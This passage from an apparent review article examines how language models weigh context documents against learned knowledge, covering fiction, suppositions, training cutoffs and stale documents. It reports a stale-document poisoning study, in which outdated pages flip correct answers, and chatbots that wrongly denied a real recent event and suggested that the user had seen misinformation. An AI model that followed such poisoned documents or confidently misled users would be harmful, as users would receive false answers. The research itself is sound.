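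The effect may be much smaller for ordinary facts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The judge model that agreed best with people rated the sentences from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings from another judge model showed an effect three to four times as large, so part of a measured effect can come from the judge. The models probably had weaker beliefs about local Czech facts than about vaccines. Zahraei and colleagues also found little effect on subjects about which models had no confident belief.

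### Three situations, three predictions

Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposed in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that studies disagree because they put models in different situations, or regimes. The framework predicts what will most influence the model's answer in each regime.

| Regime | Situation | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model sees a contradicting document and nothing else | How coherent and assertive the document is |
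| 2 | The model's own answer is also in play | How well the model knows the fact |
| 3 | The task specifies which source to use | The instruction |

To test this, Jeripity Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the number of Wikipedia page views for their subjects, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In regime 2, the model answered the question before it was given the false sentence, and its answer stayed in the conversation. In regime 3, the prompts for 100 of the questions included an instruction to use either the document or the model's own knowledge.

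The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in per cent.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer almost every time. Changing only the instruction could therefore take Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost always accepting a false sentence to almost always rejecting it.

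The prediction for regime 2 was also fairly accurate. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6 per cent of the most obscure questions and 71.0 per cent of the best known. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84.6 and 53.8 per cent. In a regression, each one-unit increase in log page views reduced the odds of switching by 31 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly fitted the pattern, switching about as often on famous facts as on obscure ones.

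Some of the conclusions go beyond the evidence. Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, with a difference of 29 to 94 percentage points between its two versions. But for DeepSeek V3 the difference was 29 points, while having the model answer first lowered its rate of adopting false answers by 43. A simpler prompt than the one in regime 2, which only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, left its rate at 98.2 per cent. Jeripity Venkata thinks regime 2 had a different effect because the model had given the answer in its own turn of the conversation, but the regime 2 prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, which may have made the model more cautious too.

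The study did not test the prediction for regime 1, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. All the documents were single sentences of similar quality, and four of the five models accepted them so readily that a better document could hardly have raised the acceptance rate. The support for the prediction comes from comparing Longpre and colleagues' results with those of Xie and colleagues. Jeripity Venkata reports that models in Longpre and colleagues' 2021 experiment ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't match the ratios in the original tables. Xie and colleagues' comparison of both kinds of passage on the same models is better evidence.

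### What shifts the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models in September 2026, repeating and extending an earlier experiment on capital cities. In the basic prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 combinations of country and false capital, and added questions on five other subjects, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

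Larger models generally kept their learned answers more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found. Part of the reason is that small models have learned fewer answers. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the questions without a false statement, and several of the smaller models could not name any of the books' authors. Those models appeared to rely on the context completely, but they had no learned answers to give instead.

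Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models. This difference disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen even the less common countries often enough. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate at which Qwen3 models kept their learned answers by 13 points on average, but raised it by 21 points in the "Instruct" versions of another family, Ministral-3.

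Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to adopt the false answer, typically by 19 points. This agrees with Xie and colleagues, but coherence may not fully explain the effect. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. The same paragraph lowered the rate in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

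The wording of the question made the largest difference. Qwen3-14B never answered the standard question with the real capital, but it gave the real capital 95 per cent of the time when the prompt instead ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The false statement earlier in the prompt was the same in both cases. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a preference for memory or context is not a stable property of a model.

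Both studies from 2026 found that the wording of a prompt can reverse a model's choice and that well-known facts are often harder to override. Their findings on model size are less consistent. Among the open-weight models, the larger ones tended to rely more on memory, but the big commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's study accepted a single false sentence almost every time. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the usual chat format and read only the first ten tokens of its reply, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering.

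It is also unclear which property of a fact makes it resistant to context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability is a better predictor than its popularity of whether context will change a model's answer, and that changeable facts are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found that the count added no predictive power once popularity was included. But most PopQA facts, such as who directed a film, don't change, and the count covered edits to the whole entry, not just the fact being tested. Neither result provides much evidence about the kind of facts used in the other study.

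Most of this evidence comes from short, invented passages about facts with a single answer. A real search may return several long pages of uneven quality. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which findings from artificial conflicts did not reliably hold for real documents.

### Which source should the model have followed?

These experiments show which source a model followed, but the researchers decide which source it should have followed when they write the answer key. Longpre and colleagues thought a model should ideally give the substitute answer. Lai and Huang count the same behaviour as an error. Xie and colleagues warn that models which accept false passages are easily deceived and that models which keep their learned answers are biased.

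The memorization ratio doesn't distinguish between accepting a correction and accepting a falsehood. Before filtering, GPT-4 answered 48.7 per cent of the PopQA questions incorrectly, and Xie and colleagues kept wrong answers in the experiment if the model held them firmly. In those cases, the contradicting passage was correct. One model, for example, had learned that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Accepting that correction lowers the ratio by the same amount as accepting that Néma is the capital of France, so a model with a ratio of zero would have accepted every correction and every falsehood.

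We could instead score true and false passages separately, as Lai and Huang do. That measures factuality rather than context-faithfulness.

The third regime comes closest to a rule about what models ought to do, because the task determines which source the model should follow. In *Task Matters* (2025), too, the effect of a conflict depends on what knowledge the task requires. A rule based on the task works when the user specifies a source. If someone attaches the Mars document and only asks where the latest Olympics took place, the experiments may help us predict the answer, but they give no reason to prefer one source. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, can make models rely more on memory or on context by changing their internal activity along a single direction, but a developer who uses this method still has to decide which source the model should favour.

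## Fiction, role-play and hypothetical questions

Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asked where Holmes lives. Its answer is that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would accept it.

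"Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is a correct answer in a quiz about detective stories but would be an error in a history of London's residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) makes the same point about "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", which is true as a quiz answer although no such person existed. An answer about an invented person can still be wrong, as "Sherlock Holmes was a plodding policeman" would be in the same quiz.

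In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues rank the document above the user's statement, so they mark both claims about Freedstadt as false. They mark the population as "unknown" because nothing establishes how many people live there.

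These verdicts mix two standards. If the answer is about the real world, the capital and the population figure are both wrong, because there is no such country. If it is about the film, the population is unknown, and so is the capital unless the film names one. An evaluator has to decide whether the answer is about the film or the world before judging any of it.

### What is true in a story

The philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed in *Truth in fiction* that sentences about fiction are often short for longer ones that begin with the operator "in such-and-such fiction". Someone who says that Holmes lives in Baker Street means that he lives there in the Holmes stories, which is true.

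Readers can check what a story states, but stories leave most things unsaid. Lewis's rule for deciding what else is true in a story uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. We consider only the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. In the Holmes stories, these are worlds where a detective called Holmes really does live in Baker Street. A claim is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it holds is more like the real world than every one where it fails.

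Conan Doyle never says whether Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station or to Waterloo. In the real London, Baker Street is nearer to Paddington, and nothing in the plot requires a different map, so in the fiction Holmes lives nearer to Paddington. *Fictional truth*, which defends a similar rule, points out that he also has two nostrils. A checker that used only the text of the stories would mark both claims as unsupported.

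Other details remain open. Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, observe that we can't tell a world where Frodo has an even number of hairs on his feet from one where the number is odd. On Lewis's account, neither claim is true in the story, which corresponds to "unknown" in Liu and colleagues' scheme. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, argue instead that there is a fact even about the number of hairs on Holmes's head. Even if they are right, an evaluator could not look that number up.

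Ding and colleagues' labels for summaries don't work when the document is false, and Lewis's rule also suggests a way to fix them. Under the rule, we keep only the real facts that are compatible with the document. If we treat the Mars document as a story, the Games take place on Mars, but Paris is still the capital of France.

A well-known objection comes from "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Conan Doyle meant a Russell's viper. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that this snake is not a constrictor and can't move in the way needed to climb a rope. The worlds most like ours therefore seem to be ones where Holmes got the case wrong, but readers take the story to be one in which he got it right.

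Lewis's second version of the rule replaces the real world with the worlds that fit the beliefs of the story's original community. It counts only overt beliefs, which nearly everyone shares and nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone shares. If Victorian readers had no common belief that vipers can't climb ropes, it is no longer true in the story that Holmes blundered. But he is right only if they shared the belief that the snake could climb. If they had no shared view, the story leaves the question open.

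The second version has its own problem. Badura and Berto describe a novel with a Jewish hero, written in Nazi Germany by an opponent of the regime. The second version could make the regime's racial beliefs true in the novel because the surrounding community held them, even though the author rejected them. So an evaluator can't simply fill the gaps in an old story with prejudices that were common when it was written.

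Stories can also contradict themselves. One Sherlock Holmes story puts Watson's only war wound in his shoulder, and another puts it in his leg. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) came to prefer dividing such a story into consistent parts and accepting whatever is true in at least one of them. It is then true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and also that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he had both wounds. A model asked where Watson was wounded should therefore mention the discrepancy, much as the correct reply in FaithEval is "conflict" when documents disagree.

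### Stories, suppositions and mistakes

A false statement in a prompt may be part of a story, something the user asks the model to suppose, or something the user believes. The right answer depends on which it is.

| Frame | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Where does Sherlock Holmes live? | At 221B Baker Street, with real facts filling the gaps |
| Explicit supposition | If cats were vegetarians, what would families feed them? | Cabbage, for example, without implying that cats really are vegetarians |
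| False presupposition | What is the capital of Freedonia, the country above New York? | It has none, because the country exists only in a film |

*Fictional truth* argues that what is true in a story is whatever would be true if the events it communicates had happened, so we can reason about stories and suppositions in the same way. We change what the premise requires and keep the rest of the world the same. For example, if cats were vegetarians, they would still have four legs.

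When a question rests on a false presupposition, the model should correct it first, because the user may otherwise leave with a firmer false belief. Such a correction is unhelpful when the user has asked the model to suppose something, since someone who writes "if cats were vegetarians" already knows that they aren't.

The wording of a question doesn't always show whether it is about fiction or reality. A Marx Brothers fan and someone who thinks Freedonia is a real country could both ask for its capital. A short answer can serve both by saying that Freedonia is a fictional country in the film *Duck Soup* and then giving whatever the film establishes about its capital.

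### Early tests with vegetarian cats

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether five early language models could follow a supposition and then set it aside. One item began "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", and continued with a sentence about what families would feed their cats. The researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "cabbages" or "fish" as the next word. A second version opened with "Because cats are carnivores", and a third kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality".

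The table shows the percentage of the time each model preferred the word that fitted the supposition, such as "cabbages", on 10,720 generated items. Higher figures are better in the first column of results, and lower figures are better in the other two.

| Model | Supposition | Real-world statement | Supposition, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 58.1 |
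| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 39.4 |

The words "In reality" made little difference to any model except GPT-3. The others had probably just associated "vegetarians" with "cabbages". GPT-3 did less well on a smaller set of sentences from psychology experiments, where its figure fell only from 68.8 to 56.2.

Another test replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "fish" is the better ending for "In fact, people feed the pets with". Adding the supposition should have made GPT-3 more likely to prefer the better ending, but the share of items on which it did so fell from 73.8 per cent with no preceding sentence to 47.6 per cent.

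Li and colleagues also found that models followed a supposition more readily when they had stronger knowledge of the fact it overrode. In the experiments with contradictory documents, however, well-known facts were often harder to override. The two results may be compatible, since "if" signals that a fact should be set aside, while a contradictory document presents a competing claim. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models were trained on more hypothetical sentences about familiar subjects.

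### Mistaking a supposition for a fact

A model can also make the reverse error and report something the text only supposes as though the text had asserted it. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral for this error. They started with 50 simple facts, such as that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, and wrote a false version and an imaginary version of each. The imaginary versions were about invented groups such as the Zogloxians, because a model can't have learned anything about them that would help or hinder it.

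They then rewrote each statement so that it no longer answered the question. Some versions used "did not", "it is unlikely that" or "might have", and others put the fact into one half of a conditional. One of these said that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, and the correct reply was "None", because the text didn't say they fought for anything.

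All the models did almost perfectly on plain statements about imaginary subjects, and most did well with "did not", but all did much worse with "might have" and the conditionals. Basmov and colleagues found that in 94.64 per cent of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten imaginary statements, it had answered as if the qualifying words weren't there, saying, for example, that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

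The models' prior knowledge made the results harder to interpret. Models often declined to answer when a hypothetical statement contradicted what they knew, so most of them scored better on false hypotheticals than on imaginary ones. Declining was the correct response, but they often did it for the wrong reason. In other cases they answered from memory. For example, when the text said that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now, a model answered that the currency was the euro, which is true but not in the text.

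Telling the models to ignore their own knowledge generally improved their scores, but they still scored differently on hypothetical and plain statements. Each condition had only 50 examples, and these models are now several generations old. The method is still useful, because a test that contains only plain statements can't show whether "if" changes a model's answers.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

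Reasoning from a supposition often takes more than one step. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterLogic, a benchmark of 1,800 arguments in nine logical patterns. Half the arguments are valid, and half have conclusions that conflict with common knowledge. An argument can be both. For instance, "all cats are dogs" implies that some cats are dogs, although both statements are false. The researchers told the models to judge whether each conclusion follows, not whether it is true.

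They tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets. On valid examples, average accuracy was 72 per cent when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted, a drop of 14 percentage points. The averages for each dataset, calculated from their results, vary widely.

| Dataset | Conclusion agrees with knowledge | Conclusion conflicts with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
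| Hierarchical Syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion) | 95.7 | 68.5 |
| LogicBench (short texts that test rules of logic) | 81.5 | 63.7 |
| FOLIO (longer chains of premises) | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| KNOT, implicit (passages with altered facts) | 32.3 | 19.1 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6 | 71.3 |
| KNOT, explicit (passages with altered facts) | 58.9 | 54.7 |

On CounterLogic itself, the gap is only about 4 points. Joishy and colleagues report that the failure occurs in all nine patterns and that the gap exceeds 30 points for two of them, including "p or q; not p; therefore q". But each pattern has the same number of examples, so if these figures cover the same data, the models must have done slightly better with unbelievable conclusions in some of the other patterns.

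The comparison is also less controlled outside CounterLogic and the syllogisms. The other datasets had no labels for whether a conclusion agreed with common knowledge, so Joishy and colleagues used the models' own judgements instead. The two groups therefore contain different problems, which may not be equally hard. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) avoided this by manually rewriting the premises of existing FOLIO problems to violate common sense.

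The 14 points come only from valid examples, so they measure the effect of a conclusion's believability more than a general loss of reasoning ability. A model that judges arguments by whether their conclusions are believable will wrongly reject a valid argument that some cats are dogs, but it will correctly reject an invalid argument for the same conclusion.

The average gap was largest on the syllogisms, but some models had almost no gap there. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 87.9 to 28.0 per cent, while a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 98.6 to 97.6, and o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.7 on both kinds of syllogism. Both reasoning models still lost about 15 points on FOLIO.

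All 11 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these gaps are a poor guide to current models. Jeripity Venkata's 2026 experiment showed that newer models can adopt a single false premise on request, but it did not require them to draw conclusions from that premise.

Joishy and colleagues reduced the average gap from 14 to 7 points by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually correct and then, in a separate turn, whether it followed from the premises. In effect, the first question asks for a judgement of factuality and the second for one of context-faithfulness. GPT-4o's accuracy on the syllogisms rose from 86.8 to 99.7 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 95.5 to 84.1. Putting both questions in one prompt brought no significant improvement.

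### When the user may act on the answer

A conversation can change frames without warning. Suppose a user who is writing a new Holmes mystery with a model asks whether a Russell's viper could really climb a bell-rope. The answer should come from zoology rather than from Holmes's theory. "Really" marks the change as plainly as "In reality" did in the cat sentences, but users often leave such words out. "How dangerous is this snake?" could be about the plot or about a snake in the user's garden.

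A character's statements can also be false within the story. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. In the song's story, Dave is lying. Likewise, when a model plays someone who believes that the Earth is flat, "the Earth is flat" may be false in the story as well as in reality. The role-play establishes only that the character believes it. An evaluator who extracts the sentence without noting that a character said it will record an error that the model didn't make.

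A role-played expert is harder to judge because users may rely on what the character tells them. Lewis notes that authors and readers sometimes understand that a fiction will follow the truth on general questions, even if its particular people and events are invented. Readers can learn from such a story, but they can also pick up errors if the author is mistaken or wants to deceive them. If a user asks a model to play a cardiologist and then describes chest pains, the medical advice has to be true, even though the doctor's name and hospital only have to fit the role.

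A model that plays a character well can give worse advice as a result. Suppose Victorian readers generally believed that brandy was a good treatment for snakebite. By Lewis's second rule, it would then be true in the Holmes stories that brandy works, and a model playing Dr Watson convincingly would prescribe it. That answer might suit a novelist, but it could delay effective treatment for someone who had just been bitten.

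The model often can't tell whether it is talking to a novelist or to someone who might follow the advice. It can let Watson recommend brandy for a snakebite and add, outside the story, that this is not a real treatment and that a snakebite needs emergency care. The model should add this note when in doubt, because briefly interrupting the novelist does much less harm than the other user could suffer without it. But adding a note about every invented detail would make fiction impossible to write, so developers' rules on role-play have to specify when a model should step out of character.

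## Outdated documents and outdated training data

Many false statements in documents and training data were true when someone wrote them. A model that repeats one gives its user a wrong answer, even though the model did not invent the claim and the source was not a hoax.

### Three dates

Whether an answer is out of date depends on when the document was written, when the training data end and when the user asks the question. Suppose Adams led a charity for ten years until March 2022, Baker led it until June 2025, and Chen has led it since. A user asks in December 2026 who the director is.

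| | Document | Memory | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document older than memory | Report from 2021: Adams | Data to early 2024: Baker | Chen |
| Document newer than memory | Report from 2024: Baker | Data to 2021: Adams | Chen |

In the first row, "Adams" is faithful to the context, "Baker" matches the latest training data, and only "Chen" is factually correct. In the second row, "Adams" and "Baker" are swapped. A model that always follows the document therefore gives an older answer than its training data would supply in the first case and a newer one in the second. A model that uses the newer source answers "Baker" both times, which is still wrong. To answer "Chen", it needs a source from after June 2025, and it can detect that need only if it has today's date.

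The software around the model often supplies that date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), Llama's chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a conversation, lists the knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and today's date on the next line. Templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 also give the two dates together.

### Why a claim needs a date

"The latest Summer Games were in Tokyo" was true in 2023 and is false now, so an evaluator has to decide which date it refers to before judging it. "As of 2023, the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo" stays true because it includes the date. It counts as true by every standard that covers 2023, including the public record and training data from that year. The Mars document describes only 2024, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

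In the charity example, the claim "Baker is the director at time t" is true when March 2022 ≤ t < June 2025. If an answer gives no date, users normally take t to be the day they asked. The reply "Baker was the director in early 2024, but this may have changed" is true and shows users that they should check, but they still won't know whom to write to now.

Some claims need a second date because the record can change. Statistical offices revise economic figures, so the same month can have an early value and a later one. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) score models against the values published at the time.

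### Why the practical cutoff can differ from the stated one

If the training text about the charity covers ten years under Adams and two under Baker, most of it probably names Adams. The model has then been trained more on the older answer, even if its official data cutoff is 2024.

Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 using monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. They called the month whose text a model predicted best its effective cutoff. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was around mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia pages in its data were versions from before 2023. The filters meant to remove duplicates had missed many old copies in the web crawls. For models trained on the Pile, a different dataset, the effective cutoff did match the date of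 the dataset's Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile's makers had included that copy three times.

Later studies test models on facts with known dates to find the date after which accuracy falls. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news events. Qian and colleagues use US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026.

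| Model | Developer's date | Measured fall in accuracy | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | News |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | News |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Economic and financial data |
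| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | Financial facts |

The two results for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart, so a model may not have a single practical cutoff. Perhaps major news events appear on many pages within weeks, while pages giving the exact inflation rate for a given month accumulate more slowly. The first fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is also hard to interpret. The model declined to answer 29 per cent of questions before the fall and 47 per cent after it, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect caution.

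Stated cutoff dates seem to have become more useful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date matches the date Anthropic calls reliable, and for the newer Haiku 5.5 all three dates are June 2026. A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of a model with knowledge of events from a few months after its stated cutoff.

Models report their own training cutoffs unreliably, so their reports can't replace measurement. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 picked the right value for 76 per cent of the facts that simple guessing rules would miss, but it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set. A mistaken cutoff can make a dated claim false. For example, a model that puts its cutoff at September 2021 might write "as of September 2021, the director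 is Baker" when Baker became director later.

### Knowing about a change but answering from before it

A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government and company chairs. It compared the probabilities the models gave the old and new names after a plain question and after one that began with "As of" and a date. With the plain question, the models preferred the old name in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. Of the cases where a model could produce the new name when given a date, only 4 to 10 per cent were true conflicts, in which the date reversed the model's preference. In those conflicts, a one-line date prefix recovered the new name 61 to 81 per cent of the time.

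The effect was much larger in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), which tested current models on one big change, Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Of 67 models, 20 gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the reorganization, which is clear evidence that they had learned about the reform. Without that reminder or a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province for at most 11 per cent of old addresses. Adding a month and year to the question raised the figure to 100 per cent for six models.

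The position of the date mattered. Phan and Nguyen also put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 per cent of places. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Today's date in the system prompt shows when the question is being asked, but the model must still infer that the question is about that date.

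Some of these answers may be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district could be asking about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used ward names that remained valid after the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in at least 85 per cent of answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of names that existed both before and after the reform.

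If the question is about the present, an answer that gives the old province fails on factuality. It may still pass on training-data consistency, since plenty of older text supports it. Bang and colleagues excuse outdated answers when the world has changed since the model's cutoff, but that exception doesn't apply to a model that has learned about the change.

### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

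Isabelle Augenstein's keynote, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, summarises an earlier experiment on whether such conflicts within a model's memory affect its response to a document. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted 5,689 questions by whether they concerned static, temporal or disputable facts. Static facts had no recorded edits in Wikidata, while temporal facts had several. Disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes.

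To measure conflict within memory, they sampled ten answers to each question without a document and grouped those with the same meaning. If there are V groups and p(g) is the probability of group g, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −(1/V) × Σ ln p(g)

A model certain of one answer scores 0, and a model divided equally between two scores 0.69. The researchers then sampled answers with a passage in the context. Some passages were original, and others had the answer replaced by a similar name. The coherent persuasion score is the average difference between the probability distributions with and without the passage, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers also counted a model as persuaded if it switched to the passage's answer.

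| Type of fact | Entropy without a passage: Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 | Persuaded, per cent: Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Temporal | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 |
| Disputable | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

All three models changed their answers most often on static facts, the facts least likely to need updating. Marjanović and colleagues explain this by conflict within the models' memory, but entropy, their direct measure of that conflict, gives the explanation little support. It was not consistently higher for temporal or disputable facts, and for Llama-2 it barely correlated with the persuasion score (r = 0.003).

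The number of edits was the best predictor of persuasion, but a weak one. Its correlation was −0.27, compared with 0.10 for popularity, so edits alone account for about 7 per cent of the variation. Several predictors combined explained 14 per cent. The three language models had only about 7 billion parameters each and answered at most 13 per cent of the static and temporal questions correctly without a passage, so they often had no correct answer in memory for a passage to override. The experiment is a reason to test changing facts separately, but it isn't enough to predict how a current model will respond to a particular page.

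### When a search returns an old page

Search systems can easily return an old page because it often resembles the current one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. A system that ranks pages by similarity to the question will score both versions almost equally.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how outdated documents affect models' answers, using 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without a document and measured how many it got wrong after seeing outdated advice.

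In one comparison with about 50 questions per model, an outdated document caused a Llama model to change 30 per cent of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and a Qwen model 37 per cent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to incorrect ones. Models followed matching up-to-date documents 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so they were using the documents without checking whether the information still applied.

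All these errors violate factuality, but an answer that follows the old document is faithful to its context. The lower figures are better evidence of a fault, because a model told to follow the document has done as instructed. An answer could satisfy both standards by stating the old advice and its year, then giving the current advice.

Printing the year on a document did little to help. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same evidence with two different question dates, one before the advice expired and one after, and their answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt included the advice's expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in all 50 cases where it should have, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Similarly, when Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models with old and new passages about Vietnam, the models didn't know about the reform and gave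 outdated answers 14 to 30 per cent of the time. Dating the passages reduced that rate by at most 4 percentage points.

A search system can instead try to remove old pages before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 points by ranking pages partly by date, but wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top. And the newest page may not contain the answer, so *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for ranking systems, includes current passages that don't answer the question alongside outdated ones that do.

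These error rates apply when a search has already returned a stale page. They don't measure how often that happens, and Augenstein reports in a keynote that conflicts between documents and a model's memory are rare in text from real searches.

### Denying recent events

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*). When WIRED asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the chatbot answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture.

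WIRED called this expected behaviour, since the model's knowledge ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead treats the failure as a product defect, because OpenAI advertises web search as a way to keep answers current. Two days after the raid, CJR's researchers asked the same question, and ChatGPT found the correct answer by searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers blame the system that decides when to search.

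The denial was factually wrong, and the training data didn't support it either. Text from before September 2024 supports the claim that Maduro was president then, but it contains no evidence about events in January 2026. Judged by training-data consistency, the correct verdict on the capture was "unknown". Context-faithfulness hardly applies, since the user supplied no document.

Perplexity, an AI search service, made a similar denial but added that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". An evaluator who splits this answer into claims will find that the claim about late 2025 is true and the denial is false. Perplexity also suggested that the user had seen misinformation, which could lead someone to distrust accurate news.

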